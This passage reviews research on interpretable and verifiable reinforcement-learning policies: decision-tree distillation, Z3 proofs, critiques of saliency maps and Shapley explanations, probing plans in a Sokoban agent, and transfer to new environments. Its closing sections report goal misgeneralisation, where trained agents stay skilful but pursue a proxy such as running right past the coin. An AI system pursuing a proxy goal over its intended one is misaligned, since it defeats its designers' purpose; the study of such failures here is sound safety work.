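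Bastani and colleagues prove that agreement can be even more misleading. In their example, the best plan is to walk left along a row of positions and turn off at one of them to collect a reward. A policy that always goes left matches this plan everywhere except at the turn, but it misses the reward and earns nothing. Always going right differs from the plan almost everywhere, yet leads to another reward nearly as large.

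The weights also produced smaller trees. VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes to win every point in the video game Pong, while DAgger without weights needed 7,967. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) later showed that VIPER's trees do not have the best possible balance of size and performance.

### What the proofs covered

The most complete proof concerned a toy version of Pong, in which a ball bounces off three walls and the policy moves a paddle along the bottom. VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in tests. The tree and the ball's motion both follow piecewise linear rules, so the researchers could describe every game of up to 40 steps with linear inequalities. They used the solver Z3 to search for a starting position in the upper half of the screen from which the ball would fail to return there. If none exists, the ball always returns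 to the upper half, where the same argument applies again, so the tree never loses.

Z3 found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss. The researchers had tested the original network over 50 games, and a policy that loses almost 6% of its games can still win 50 in a row, so it is unsurprising that testing missed the fault.

The researchers traced the miss to a part of the tree that chose a clearly bad action, and added one test at the top to override it. Z3 then proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses. The original network didn't fail from this starting position, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it failed from others.

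Their other proofs were narrower:

| System | Result | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Cart with a balancing pole, moving right | The pole stays up | First ten steps only, with simplified physics |
| Cart with a balancing pole, standing still | The pole returns to upright | Very small initial deviations, with approximate physics |
| Atari Pong | Small errors in the inputs don't change the action | Five game states, with no proof about winning |

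The second result needed a different teacher because the original network and its tree were not stable, although both earned the maximum reward. The reward only required the pole not to fall below a certain height. For Atari Pong, the researchers had no equations for the game, so they couldn't prove anything about who would win. Checking the tree at one state took less than three seconds. Checking a comparable network took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes at each of four states, and the check at the fifth hadn't finished after an hour.

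### Policies as programs

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for short programs instead of trees to drive a simulated racing car. They wrote a sketch that fixed the general form of the program and left the details open. It allowed only PID controllers and conditions for switching between them. A PID controller responds to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Engineers have used such controllers for decades, so they would recognise the result.

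One program controls acceleration. If the car is almost exactly on the centre line, the target engine speed is 0.44 on the simulator's scale, and otherwise it is 0.40. The program then calculates

acceleration = 3.97 × (target − speed) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five errors) + 48.79 × (previous speed − speed)

Only two of the car's 29 sensors appear in it.

To find such programs, the researchers first trained a neural network to drive. The search then lists programs similar to the current one, shortest first, and adjusts the numbers in them so that their output is close to the network's. The best program drives a lap, and the network's action for each situation along the way is added to the examples used for this comparison. The search stops when the reward no longer improves.

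Both the sketch and the network were important. Without the sketch, 12 hours of searching produced no program that could finish a race. Without the network, the search found a slow program for the easier of two tracks and none for the harder one.

Verma and colleagues also proved properties of the programs. For example, if the engine speed barely changes over six readings, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49. They also proved limits on the size of the steering and acceleration commands, but these were of little use because the simulator already restricts both.

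### Training the tree directly

Distillation optimises a neural network but deploys a decision tree that imitates it. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that the result performs poorly whenever a tree can't approximate the network well. Marton, Grams and colleagues therefore train the tree itself with SYMPOL, a method they described in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) and presented at a conference in 2025.

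SYMPOL passes each test through a smooth curve and rounds the result. If the input is 0.4 above the threshold, the curve gives 0.60, which rounds to 1, meaning yes. The tree acts on the rounded answer, so it is an ordinary decision tree at every stage of training. When the algorithm calculates how to improve the tree, it ignores the rounding and uses the slope of the curve, here 0.24, to work out which way to move the threshold. It selects the input for each test in a similar way. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) emphasises that the reinforcement learning algorithm doesn't need to be modified. During training, a neural network still estimates the value of each state, but the finished policy doesn't use it.

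Trees are less stable to train than networks, because a change to the first test can redirect almost every decision. Marton and colleagues compensate by collecting more experience between updates as training progresses. The table shows average returns over 25 episodes, five from each of five training runs:

| Task | Neural network | SYMPOL | Distilled tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 476 |
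| Acrobot | −72 | −80 | −75 |
| LunarLander | 241 | −57 | −150 |
| Mountain car | 95 | 94 | 96 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −323 | −854 |

SYMPOL's trees averaged 50.5 nodes after redundant branches were removed, and the distilled trees averaged 291.6. The smaller trees nearly matched the network on three of the tasks but failed badly on LunarLander, where a return of 200 counts as solved.

The researchers also used a tree to find a fault. In a small grid world, an agent had to avoid lava and reach a goal that was always in the top right corner. It succeeded every time, but its tree had only rules for following the wall and avoiding lava, and none for finding the goal. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as did agents with neural networks. When they retrained with random positions, the new tree included tests for the goal, and the agent solved the altered worlds.

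This is good evidence that reading a policy can reveal a fault that doesn't show in its score. But it is only one case, in an environment designed to provoke this kind of fault, and moving the goal would have exposed it without a tree.

### Pruning a large tree

Engineers can shrink a large decision tree instead of training a small one. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), a study still under revision, Ringer and Tokic distil neural networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves, using the approach of *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They then remove branches in stages.

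One paper compares two simple ways to prune a decision tree, limiting its depth or merging branches that nearly always lead to the same action, with a new method that counts how often the policy uses each node. The new method removes the least-used nodes in batches and runs the policy again. If the average return falls too far, it splits the batch in half and tries each half separately, until it finds the nodes that matter. This method did best on most tasks and reduced a CartPole tree to six leaves without loss of performance.

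On a version of LunarLander, the results were uneven:

| Leaves | Average return | Spread (±) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 713 | 218.1 | 120.1 |
| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 | 164.4 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 | 157.2 |

The 32-leaf tree did better than trees several times its size, and its average was above the threshold of 200. Removing one more leaf lowered the average by 38 and greatly increased the spread. That leaf may have prevented crashes, or the difference may be partly noise. The 32-leaf tree would need a new test, like any policy chosen for its test results.

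Removing rarely used nodes is also dangerous because emergency branches are rarely used by design, and the average return can hide their loss. Suppose the warehouse robot earns 12 per episode, and one branch makes it brake for a forklift in one episode in 1,000. Without the branch, that episode returns −88, but the average falls only to 11.9. A test of 100 episodes has a 90% chance of including no forklift that requires braking. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that some rarely visited nodes are crucial, but their safeguard is based on the average return. It would be safer to stage known hazards after every cut and reject any cut that caused a collision.

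### Does readability cost performance?

Rudin and colleagues reject the common assumption that a readable model must perform worse, arguing that there is no scientific evidence for a general trade-off. Many problems have a large set of models that perform almost equally well, and the larger this set is, the more likely it is to contain a simple one. As a rough check, they suggest training several very different kinds of model. If all perform similarly, a simple one probably exists. They add that people can find and correct errors more easily in a model they understand, which ultimately makes it more accurate. The grid-world agent is a small example of this.

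They do accept that very small models usually lose accuracy. Most of their evidence also comes from supervised learning, where a model makes separate predictions and one mistake doesn't change the next input. They wrote in 2021 that they knew of no general method for reinforcement learning that was both interpretable and high-performing.

The experiments with policies give a mixed picture. Lap times are in seconds, so lower is better. In the other rows, higher is better.

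| Task and source | Network | Readable policy | Size of readable policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues | 21 | 21 | 769 nodes |
| Simulated running robot, Bastani and colleagues | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 nodes |
| Simulated running robot, Ringer and Tokic | 8,898 | 5,023 | up to 2,047 nodes |
| Simulated two-legged walker, Ringer and Tokic | 3,917 | 1,815 | up to 2,047 nodes |
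| Easier race track, Verma and colleagues | 54 | 62 | at most five nested conditions |
| Harder race track, Verma and colleagues | 110 | 159 | at most five nested conditions |

On the walking and running tasks, the trees either lost about half of the return or had far too many nodes for a person to read. The racing programs' lap times on the training track were 13% and 45% slower than the network's. But on four tracks not used in training, the programs finished every race and the networks crashed every time, so the programs would be the better choice when finishing matters more than speed.

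When a search finds only poor small trees, it may have missed a good one. CART, the usual algorithm for fitting trees, chooses one test at a time and never corrects a bad choice. Rudin and colleagues give an example from supervised learning in which CART built a tree with 16 leaves and 69% test accuracy, while a method that optimised the whole tree found one with nine leaves and 73% test accuracy.

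In the broadest comparison, Kohler and colleagues distilled networks into about 40,000 policies, including trees, linear formulas and small networks. No type was best everywhere. A small network offered the best balance of return and simplicity on LunarLander, and a tree did on Pong. On LunarLander, policies could become simpler up to a point without losing return. None of the policies solved the submarine game Seaquest, whose state consists of 180 numbers, but the trees in the study were small and a larger one might have solved it. The number of inputs was the most important factor in predicting how simple a good policy could be.

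Kohler and colleagues also found that simpler networks were much faster to verify. A small network can therefore be a reasonable choice for someone who wants proofs about the policy but doesn't need to read it.

### When the input is an image

All of these policies take meaningful quantities as input. Bastani and colleagues' tree for Pong uses the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, which are extracted from the screen beforehand. Kohler and colleagues used versions of the Atari games that list objects instead of pixels. Verma and colleagues' method works only with inputs of this kind.

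A camera image doesn't come with a list of meaningful variables. A decision tree could test individual pixels, but a rule such as "brake if pixel 4,071 is dark" wouldn't help a supervisor, however short the tree. *ReShap* (2026) uses a neural network to reduce each state to a smaller set of features, then fits decision trees and linear models to those features. The resulting rules may be short, but if nobody knows what a feature represents, a rule that tests it is no easier to understand than the original network.

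For image classification, Rudin and colleagues recommend networks designed to be interpretable, such as those that compare parts of a new image with stored examples. They report that these networks can be as accurate as ordinary ones, but they list using them for policies as an open problem.

Engineers can also divide the system in two. A neural network locates people and forklifts in the camera image, and a readable decision tree selects the robot's action. A supervisor can then check the tree, and a solver can prove that the robot stops whenever the reported distance is below 1 metre. The proof doesn't cover people the network fails to detect, and only testing can show how often that happens.

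## Do explanations of a neural-network policy describe what it really does?

An owner who can't find a readable policy that performs well enough may keep the neural network and rely on post-hoc explanations. Suppose the warehouse robot brakes in front of a worker, and the explanation is that it detected a person. If the network actually reacts to the yellow vests that all the workers wear, the explanation is wrong, and people may not notice the error until the robot fails to brake for a visitor without a vest.

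*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by what they explain. Some methods explain one action, such as why a robot braked. Others explain a sequence of events, such as how the robot got stuck in an aisle, and others explain the whole policy, such as when the robot brakes in general. An earlier survey by Milani and colleagues also has a category for methods that trace behaviour to the agent's training experience or to parts of the decision problem. These explanations aren't interchangeable, because a supervisor who knows why the robot braked once can't tell from that when it will fail to brake.

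A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to change for the agent to act differently, for example "without the vest, the robot would have driven on". Anyone can test this claim by removing the vest. Saulières notes, however, that reinforcement learning research has produced relatively few methods for generating such explanations.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heat map that marks which regions of an image most affect a network's output. The network scores each possible action. To make the map, software blurs one small patch of the image, runs the network again and measures how much the scores change. It repeats this across the whole image and colours each patch by the size of the change. If blurring the patch with the worker lowers the robot network's score for braking from 3 to 0.5, that patch will be bright.

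Other versions calculate how sensitive the scores are to each pixel, paint over whole objects with the background colour, or display the attention weights that some networks compute. All these maps show which region mattered, but not which feature of it mattered. The worker and the vest occupy the same pixels, so a bright patch there could mean that the network responds to either one. Blurring also creates images unlike any in the training data, so the network's response to them may reveal little about how it usually behaves.

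In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined 46 claims from 11 papers that used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents. Forty of the claims tried to explain what the agent had learned, but only three of the 46 came with further evidence. Some claims were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

Atrey and colleagues proposed testing each explanation by turning it into a prediction, then changing the game itself, for example by moving an object, to see whether the prediction holds. They tried this on agents playing two Atari games.

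In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A well-known claim is that agents learn to open a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it. The saliency map seemed to support this because it was bright around the tunnel. If the tunnel was the reason for the brightness, the bright region should have moved with it. But when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. Moving the ball and paddle too didn't restore the original pattern. The researchers measured only saliency, not where the agent sent the ball, so the test undermines the evidence for the claim but doesn't disprove the claim.

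In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. The researchers froze the score, reset it at intervals, replaced it with random numbers or made it count down. Each change hurt the agent's performance to a different degree, often because the agent died early, so it did depend on the score. But the saliency of the score followed nearly the same course in every case. The saliency map correctly identified something the agent used, which a designer might want to remove from the screen, but it couldn't show how the agent used it.

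The third test concerned enemies in Amidar, which seemed more salient when they were close to the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed only weak correlations between distance and saliency, positive for some enemies and negative for others. Moving the enemies closer or further away also had almost no effect, so the pattern the researchers thought they had seen was mostly absent.

These agents used an algorithm from 2016, and two games are too few to show how often saliency maps mislead, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The testing method is still useful because it works for any explanation that makes a prediction.

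### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its members. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, use them to divide the credit for a network's decision among its inputs, or features. For feature i out of n, the Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C and i) − v(C)],

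where the sum runs over every set C of the other features. Here v(C) is the network's average output over all visited states that share the current values of the features in C. The formula therefore measures how much the expected output changes when we learn feature i, averaged over all the orders in which we could learn the features.

Suppose the robot's network outputs 1 (brake) if a person is near and the robot is moving fast, and 0 (drive on) otherwise. A person is near in 10% of states, the robot is moving fast in 50%, and the two are independent. In the current state both are true, so the robot brakes.

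| What we know | Average output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 |
| A person is near | 0.50 |
| The robot is moving fast | 0.10 |
| Both | 1.00 |

We could learn about the person first or second, so that feature's value is ½ × (0.50 − 0.05) + ½ × (1.00 − 0.10) = 0.675. The value for speed is ½ × (0.10 − 0.05) + ½ × (1.00 − 0.50) = 0.275. The two values add up to 0.95, the difference between the actual output and the average. With 16 features there are 65,536 possible sets, so software usually estimates the values.

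This calculation can give credit to a feature that the network ignores. Suppose the network brakes whenever it detects a vest, at any speed, and that people and vests always appear together, in 10% of states. Learning that either one is present raises the expected output from 0.1 to 1, and learning about the other then adds nothing. The two features split the increase of 0.9 equally, so the person gets a value of 0.45 even though the network ignores it.

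Filling in the unknown features independently of the known ones could avoid this problem. But the network would have to respond to states that never occur, such as a vest with nobody in it. Qian and Zhao average over visited states to preserve the correlations between features. Only an experiment with a person without a vest, or a vest without a person, can show whether the person or the vest makes the robot brake.

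### Simpler models that imitate the network

A Shapley value explains one decision. To describe a whole policy, Qian and Zhao distil the network into a simpler model, called a surrogate. They extend an earlier method, SILVER, which worked only for agents with two actions:

1. Run the network for 1,000 episodes, reduce each screen to 16 features and calculate their Shapley values in each state.
2. Group the states by their Shapley values into as many clusters as there are actions.
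3. For each pair of clusters, find the state closest to the boundary between them.
4. Ask the network which action it takes in that state.
5. Fit a decision tree or a regression formula to these examples.

Step 4 is the new part. SILVER inferred the action from the nearest clusters, which becomes ambiguous when there are more than two.

The Atari game MsPacman has nine actions and therefore 36 pairs of clusters, so the surrogate learns from only 36 states. Even so, a tree built this way scored slightly higher than the network it imitated. In RoadRunner, a tree also outscored its network but chose the same action in only 54.7% of states. That tree might be a good replacement for the network, but it is a poor explanation because it would wrongly predict almost half of the network's actions. A regression formula for MsPacman agreed with its network in 82.9% of states, yet played noticeably worse.

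*ReShap*, a follow-up, fits the surrogate to every state the network visits in its test episodes. The Shapley values no longer influence the surrogate and serve only as commentary. In MsPacman, the surrogate trees earned almost exactly the same return as two of the three networks.

The results were less consistent in LunarLander. For one network, a tree agreed with 78% of the network's actions but earned 46% of its return, while a regression formula agreed with 73% of the actions and earned 198% of the return. The paper therefore treats return as the main measure and agreement as secondary. Prioritizing return makes sense for choosing a replacement, but an explanation has to describe the network in use, including its mistakes.

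The third MsPacman network chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so its tree had a single leaf. *ReShap* sets this case aside because every surrogate trivially matches such a network. But this tree could be the paper's most useful explanation for the network's owner, since it shows at a glance that the network's choice doesn't depend on the screen.

### A test with 50 readers

*ReShap* also includes a study in which 50 people each looked at four situations from MsPacman and worked out which action a decision tree would choose. The researchers recorded their answers and how long they took, then asked them to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

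One question gave 6,187.5 for feature 2, 765.0 for feature 4 and 6,892.5 for feature 12. These values match the tree in Qian and Zhao's paper, which gives action 7 when feature 12 is below 14,173, feature 4 is below 2,305 and feature 2 is below 6,695. They don't match the tree printed in *ReShap*, whose first test is whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. The participants therefore probably read the older tree, which came from the method with 36 examples.

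The paper presents the answers, times and ratings as charts and concludes that its method preserves human comprehension and trust. The study's design can't support such a broad conclusion, because no comparison group received a different explanation or none, and all 200 answers concern four situations, one tree and one game. Participants also predicted the tree's actions, not the network's. A person can make three comparisons correctly without knowing what feature 12 means or whether the network would choose the same action.

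*ReShap* prints its trees cut down to three levels but reports the returns of the full trees, so a printed tree is a different policy from the one the researchers tested.

### Reading and altering a network's plans

Researchers can examine a network's internal activations, the numbers it calculates between input and output, instead of imitating the network from outside. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this with an agent that plays Sokoban in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Citing Atrey and colleagues, they avoided saliency maps because conclusions drawn from them can depend on subjective interpretation.

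In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. Some pushes are irreversible and make the level impossible to solve, so planning ahead helps. The agent was model-free, meaning that it had no explicit model of the game to predict the results of its actions. It behaved as if it planned, but a large collection of learned rules of thumb might have produced the same behaviour.

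The researchers guessed that a planning agent would need to represent, for each square, the direction from which it will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each answer is up, down, left, right or never. The network stores 32 numbers for each square in each of its three layers. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights to score each of the five answers, and picks the highest.

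A probe with only 160 weights is too simple to work out a plan. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000. The probes predicted the agent's later moves far better than similar probes that read the board directly, so the network must have calculated much of this information itself.

The researchers drew the decoded answers as arrows on the board, and the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, with occasional gaps. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and the agent appeared to replace routes that turned out to be blocked. The decoded plans became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

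A network can contain information that it never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the plans to test whether the agent used them. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They then added the probe's weights for "never" to the stored numbers for squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long route. They counted the alteration as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the experiment with random weights of similar size.

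The table shows the success rates in 200 levels where the agent can walk two routes and 200 where a box has two routes.

| Layer altered | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights also worked fairly often, and their results varied widely between repetitions, so disturbing the network at random can sometimes send the agent the long way round. But the probe weights worked much more often, especially for the agent's own route. In the examples shown, the decoded plan also switched to the long route, as it should if the agent was following it.

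This is much stronger evidence than a bright patch on a saliency map, because the researchers used their explanation to predict and control what the agent did over a whole episode. If engineers could decode the warehouse robot's route in advance in the same way, they could stop the robot before it entered the loading bay.

Applying the method to such a robot would be harder. The researchers had to guess what the agent represents, and the Sokoban network's memory has the same layout as the board. A network that processes camera images may have no such structure. They also found evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they say it is unclear whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Even in Sokoban, attempts to alter the box's route failed in about a fifth of levels in the best layer, so the decoded plan doesn't fully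 determine what the agent does.

### What would justify relying on an explanation?

An explanation that is accurate on average is of limited use to an owner deciding whether to let the warehouse robot work near visitors. As the earlier comparison of decision trees showed, a surrogate can match the network in 99% of states and still be wrong whenever a forklift is close. Its accuracy therefore has to be measured separately in rare, dangerous situations. If the surrogate matched the network in all of 300 independent forklift encounters, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that it is wrong in fewer than 1% of such encounters. Both surrogate papers report only averages over the states that agents visit.

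The explanation should also correctly predict what the policy does when someone changes the situation. If the explanation is that the robot brakes for people, engineers can test it by placing a dummy without a vest in the robot's path. One correct prediction isn't enough, since a network that brakes for a standing dummy might not brake for a kneeling person. Engineers can test a language model's written reasoning in much the same way.

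Finally, the explanation should help the people who rely on it to make better decisions, which is different from making them more confident. Imagine a study in which operators review 100 policies, half of which have a hidden fault, and decide which ones to approve. The results might look like this:

| | Sound policies approved | Faulty policies approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 70% | 50% |
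| Explanation that only reassures | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Explanation that reveals faults | 90% | 30% | 80% |

Suppose a reassuring explanation raises the approval rate from 70% to 90% without helping any operator tell good policies from bad ones, while an explanation that reveals faults lowers it to 60% because many of the policies don't deserve approval. The reassuring explanation would probably score higher in a trust survey. To test whether explanations help operators tell good policies from bad ones, researchers would need policies with known faults, such as the grid-world agent that had learned to follow walls but not to look for its goal.

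## Will a policy still work when the task or the environment changes?

Suppose a company has tested the warehouse robot thoroughly in one building and now wants to use it in another. The new building has brighter lights and a smoother floor, and it stores glass instead of books. The test results from the first building may be a poor guide to how the robot will perform in the second, depending on what has changed.

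Behdin and colleagues sorted changes after deployment by cause. Engineers can't predict how well a policy will work after a change unless they know which part of the decision problem is different.

| Change | In the warehouse | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | New lighting, repainted shelves | The physics, the goal and the best action |
| Dynamics | A slippery floor, worn wheels | What the robot sees and what counts as success |
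| Reward | Damage costs ten times as much | The building and how the robot moves in it |
| Task | Unloading lorries instead of fetching items | Perhaps only the robot |

A change in appearance should make no difference to what the robot does, but a neural network that has learned to rely on the colour of the shelves may act differently when they are repainted. After a change in dynamics, an action that used to be safe, such as braking late, may cause a collision. After a change in reward, the robot behaves as before, which may no longer be what its owner wants.

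It also matters whether the agent may practise in the new conditions. Zero-shot transfer means using the policy there without further training. With fine-tuning, the robot continues training in the new building, so it makes its mistakes there. A policy that averages 3 on its first day and 10 after 1,000 practice shifts may have transferred well in that it learned quickly, but a claim about first-day safety depends on the zero-shot result.

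### New levels of the same game

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games in which a program generates the levels. Each game keeps the same rules, but layouts, graphics and object positions vary between levels. Researchers train an agent on a fixed set of levels and test it on others from the same generator. The generalisation gap is the training score minus the test score.

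Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 game levels. In almost every game, agents trained on a small set did much worse on new levels than on their training levels, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. Larger neural networks did better on new levels.

In another experiment, the levels always came in the same order, and the episode ended when the agent failed one. Agents became competent at the first several levels of most games, but when the researchers shuffled the levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general. A warehouse robot that trains on one route through one building could similarly learn little that helps it on other routes or in other buildings.

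The agents in these experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still report the gap, and it is easy to misread. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared trained agents with a policy that chooses every action at random. The agents trained on 200 levels for 8 million steps. Four of the eight games show why the comparison matters:

| Game | Generalisation gap | Trained agent, new levels | Random play, new levels |
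|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot | 1.22 | 22.89 | −2.66 |
| Miner | 1.55 | 5.93 | 1.17 |
| Heist | 1.54 | 2.88 | 3.15 |
| CoinRun | 0.02 | 5.72 | 3.28 |

Miner and Heist have almost the same gap between old and new levels, but the agents learned something useful for new levels in Miner and not in Heist. Heist gives a reward of 10 for completing a level and nothing otherwise, so the scores correspond to completing about 29% of new levels for the trained agents and about 32% for random play. That difference could easily be due to chance. In CoinRun, the gap is close to zero because the agents were equally mediocre on old and new levels.

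More training didn't help in the game Heist. After 25 million steps, agents completed 69% of the training levels but only 30% of the new ones, which was still no better than random play. These runs also used more parallel copies of the game than the shorter runs, so training length wasn't the only difference.

Keshari also found that the rule for choosing actions can greatly change a policy's score. A trained network gives each action a probability, and the agent can either draw an action at random using these probabilities or always take the most probable one. In Miner, agents that drew their actions scored 5.93 on new levels. When the same networks always took the most probable action, they scored 0.60, which is worse than random play. An agent that always takes an action it only slightly prefers can get stuck where a more random one would eventually move on, although Keshari didn't isolate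 the cause. Testing a policy with one rule therefore doesn't show how well it will work when deployed with the other.

This is a preprint by one independent researcher with little computing power, and most of the agents were weak by the benchmark's standards. Its scores therefore don't show what well-trained agents can do. But Keshari notes that Cobbe and colleagues' own agents ended with a score of only about 2 on new levels in the easy version of Heist, so the failure in that game isn't limited to agents trained with little computing power.

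### Training in many simulators at once

No company has 10,000 warehouses to train in, but it can simulate them. Domain randomisation gives each simulated episode different settings, such as the friction of the floor, the weight of the load and the delay in the motors. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, treat it as maximising the average return over a fixed distribution of simulators:

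maximise E[V(π; θ)], with θ drawn from Λ

Here θ is one combination of settings, V(π; θ) is the average return of policy π under those settings, and Λ is the distribution the engineers chose.

Training a policy on a range of simulated conditions protects against errors in any single simulator. If the engineers don't know the friction of the real floor, they can train the robot on a range of values that probably includes it. The policy must then either brake early enough for every floor in that range or estimate the friction from the robot's movements.

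However, the objective is still an average. Suppose 2% of the simulated warehouses have wet floors, and a policy that brakes late earns 12 per shift on a dry floor and −88 on a wet one. Like Policy B, it averages 10, the same as a cautious policy that earns 10 everywhere. But its collisions all happen in the warehouses with wet floors, so a company that installs it in one of them will get −88 on every shift.

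Randomisation also can't prepare a policy for conditions that the engineers left out. If every simulated floor is level, varying the friction doesn't teach the robot to drive on a ramp.

Figure AI reports in *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that it trained a walking policy for humanoid robots entirely in simulation, on thousands of virtual robots with different physical properties. The virtual robots walked on varied terrain and had to recover from trips, slips and shoves. The company says that ten real robots then walked using the same network, with no further training or adjustment.

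This claim comes from Figure AI itself, which gives no failure rate, test duration or number of falls. If each of the ten robots had completed one walk without falling, the result would still be compatible with a fall rate of up to 26%. All ten were the same model, so they tested the policy on small differences between robots more than on new surroundings. Randomisation alone doesn't explain the success either, because the robots also correct their joint forces about a thousand times a second to compensate for errors in the simulated motors. Yang and colleagues also moved a humanoid trained to avoid obstacles from simulation to hardware, but they too published no success rates. These demonstrations make it fairly clear that zero-shot transfer to a real humanoid is possible, but they don't measure how reliable it is.

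### The right skills and the wrong goal

In the failures above, the agent lacks the skill to perform well in new conditions. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated a different failure they called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains skilful in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal.

Their best-known example uses CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward, 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right end.

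Here "goal" describes the agent's behaviour, and the researchers didn't claim to have found a goal inside the network. Running to the right is a proxy, something that coincided with the reward in training. Other proxies, such as heading for the wall at the end, could explain the same behaviour, but follow-up tests favoured "move right".

Returns on the training levels can't reveal this fault. An agent that heads for the coin and one that heads right both reach the coin on every training level and earn 10, so their average returns and CVaRs are the same. New levels from the same generator don't help, because the coin is at the right end there too, so the generalisation gap could be zero. Even 30,000 test episodes without a failure on these levels would be no evidence against the fault. The two agents differ only on levels where the coin is somewhere else.

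Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in other games. Agents trained to reach a yellow line in a maze later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In a game that rewards using keys to open chests, the training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. When the researchers reversed the ratio, agents kept collecting keys they didn't need before opening the remaining chests.

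The warehouse robot could fail in the same way if the packing station stood against the north wall in every training layout. The robot could learn to go north, and in a building with the station in the south, it would then carry each item quickly and safely to the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues argue that this kind of failure can be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can do more harm than one that gets stuck.

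### How many revealing examples are enough?

The obvious remedy is to include training levels where the intended goal and the proxy lead to different behaviour. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a related experiment in which an agent trained with the coin always somewhere in the last 20% of the level could find coins anywhere.

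Such small changes don't always work. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner. When they placed the cheese at random in a region around the corner, agents kept using the corner as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain why rare examples may fail to teach an agent the intended goal instead of a proxy. If 2% of CoinRun levels have a misplaced coin, an agent that always misses those coins loses only 0.2 points out of 10 on average. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so it may stop at a policy with a loss of that size. They prove that, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that fully pursues the proxy can count as good enough if the share of levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal is no greater than the error that training tolerates. The theorem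 shows only that such a policy is possible. Whether training finds it depends on which goal is easier to learn.

They propose to minimise the worst-case regret instead. Regret is the difference between the best return that any policy could earn under given conditions and the return that this policy earns. In the example with wet floors, suppose no policy can beat 12 on a dry floor or 10 on a wet one:

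| | Regret on a dry floor | Regret on a wet floor | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious policy | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Late-braking policy | 0 | 98 | 98 |

The cautious policy has the lower worst-case regret, however rare wet floors are. If every policy fails badly in one simulated building, their regret there is zero, so we can still rank the policies by worst-case regret, but not by worst-case return.

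In practice, a second program searches for levels on which the agent has high regret and gives the agent more of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this with domain randomisation in three kinds of maze, varying the share of revealing levels from 0.001% to 10%. With domain randomisation, agents needed a share of about 10% to generalise well in two of the mazes and 1% in the third. With the best regret-based method, they generalised well in all three mazes at every share tested.

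That method calculated the best possible return on each level exactly, which a real project would not be able to do. When the researchers instead estimated the best possible return from the best the agent had achieved so far, the results were less reliable. In the maze with keys and chests, agents rarely opened many chests by chance on revealing levels, so the estimated regret was too low, and one of the regret-based methods did worse than domain randomisation.

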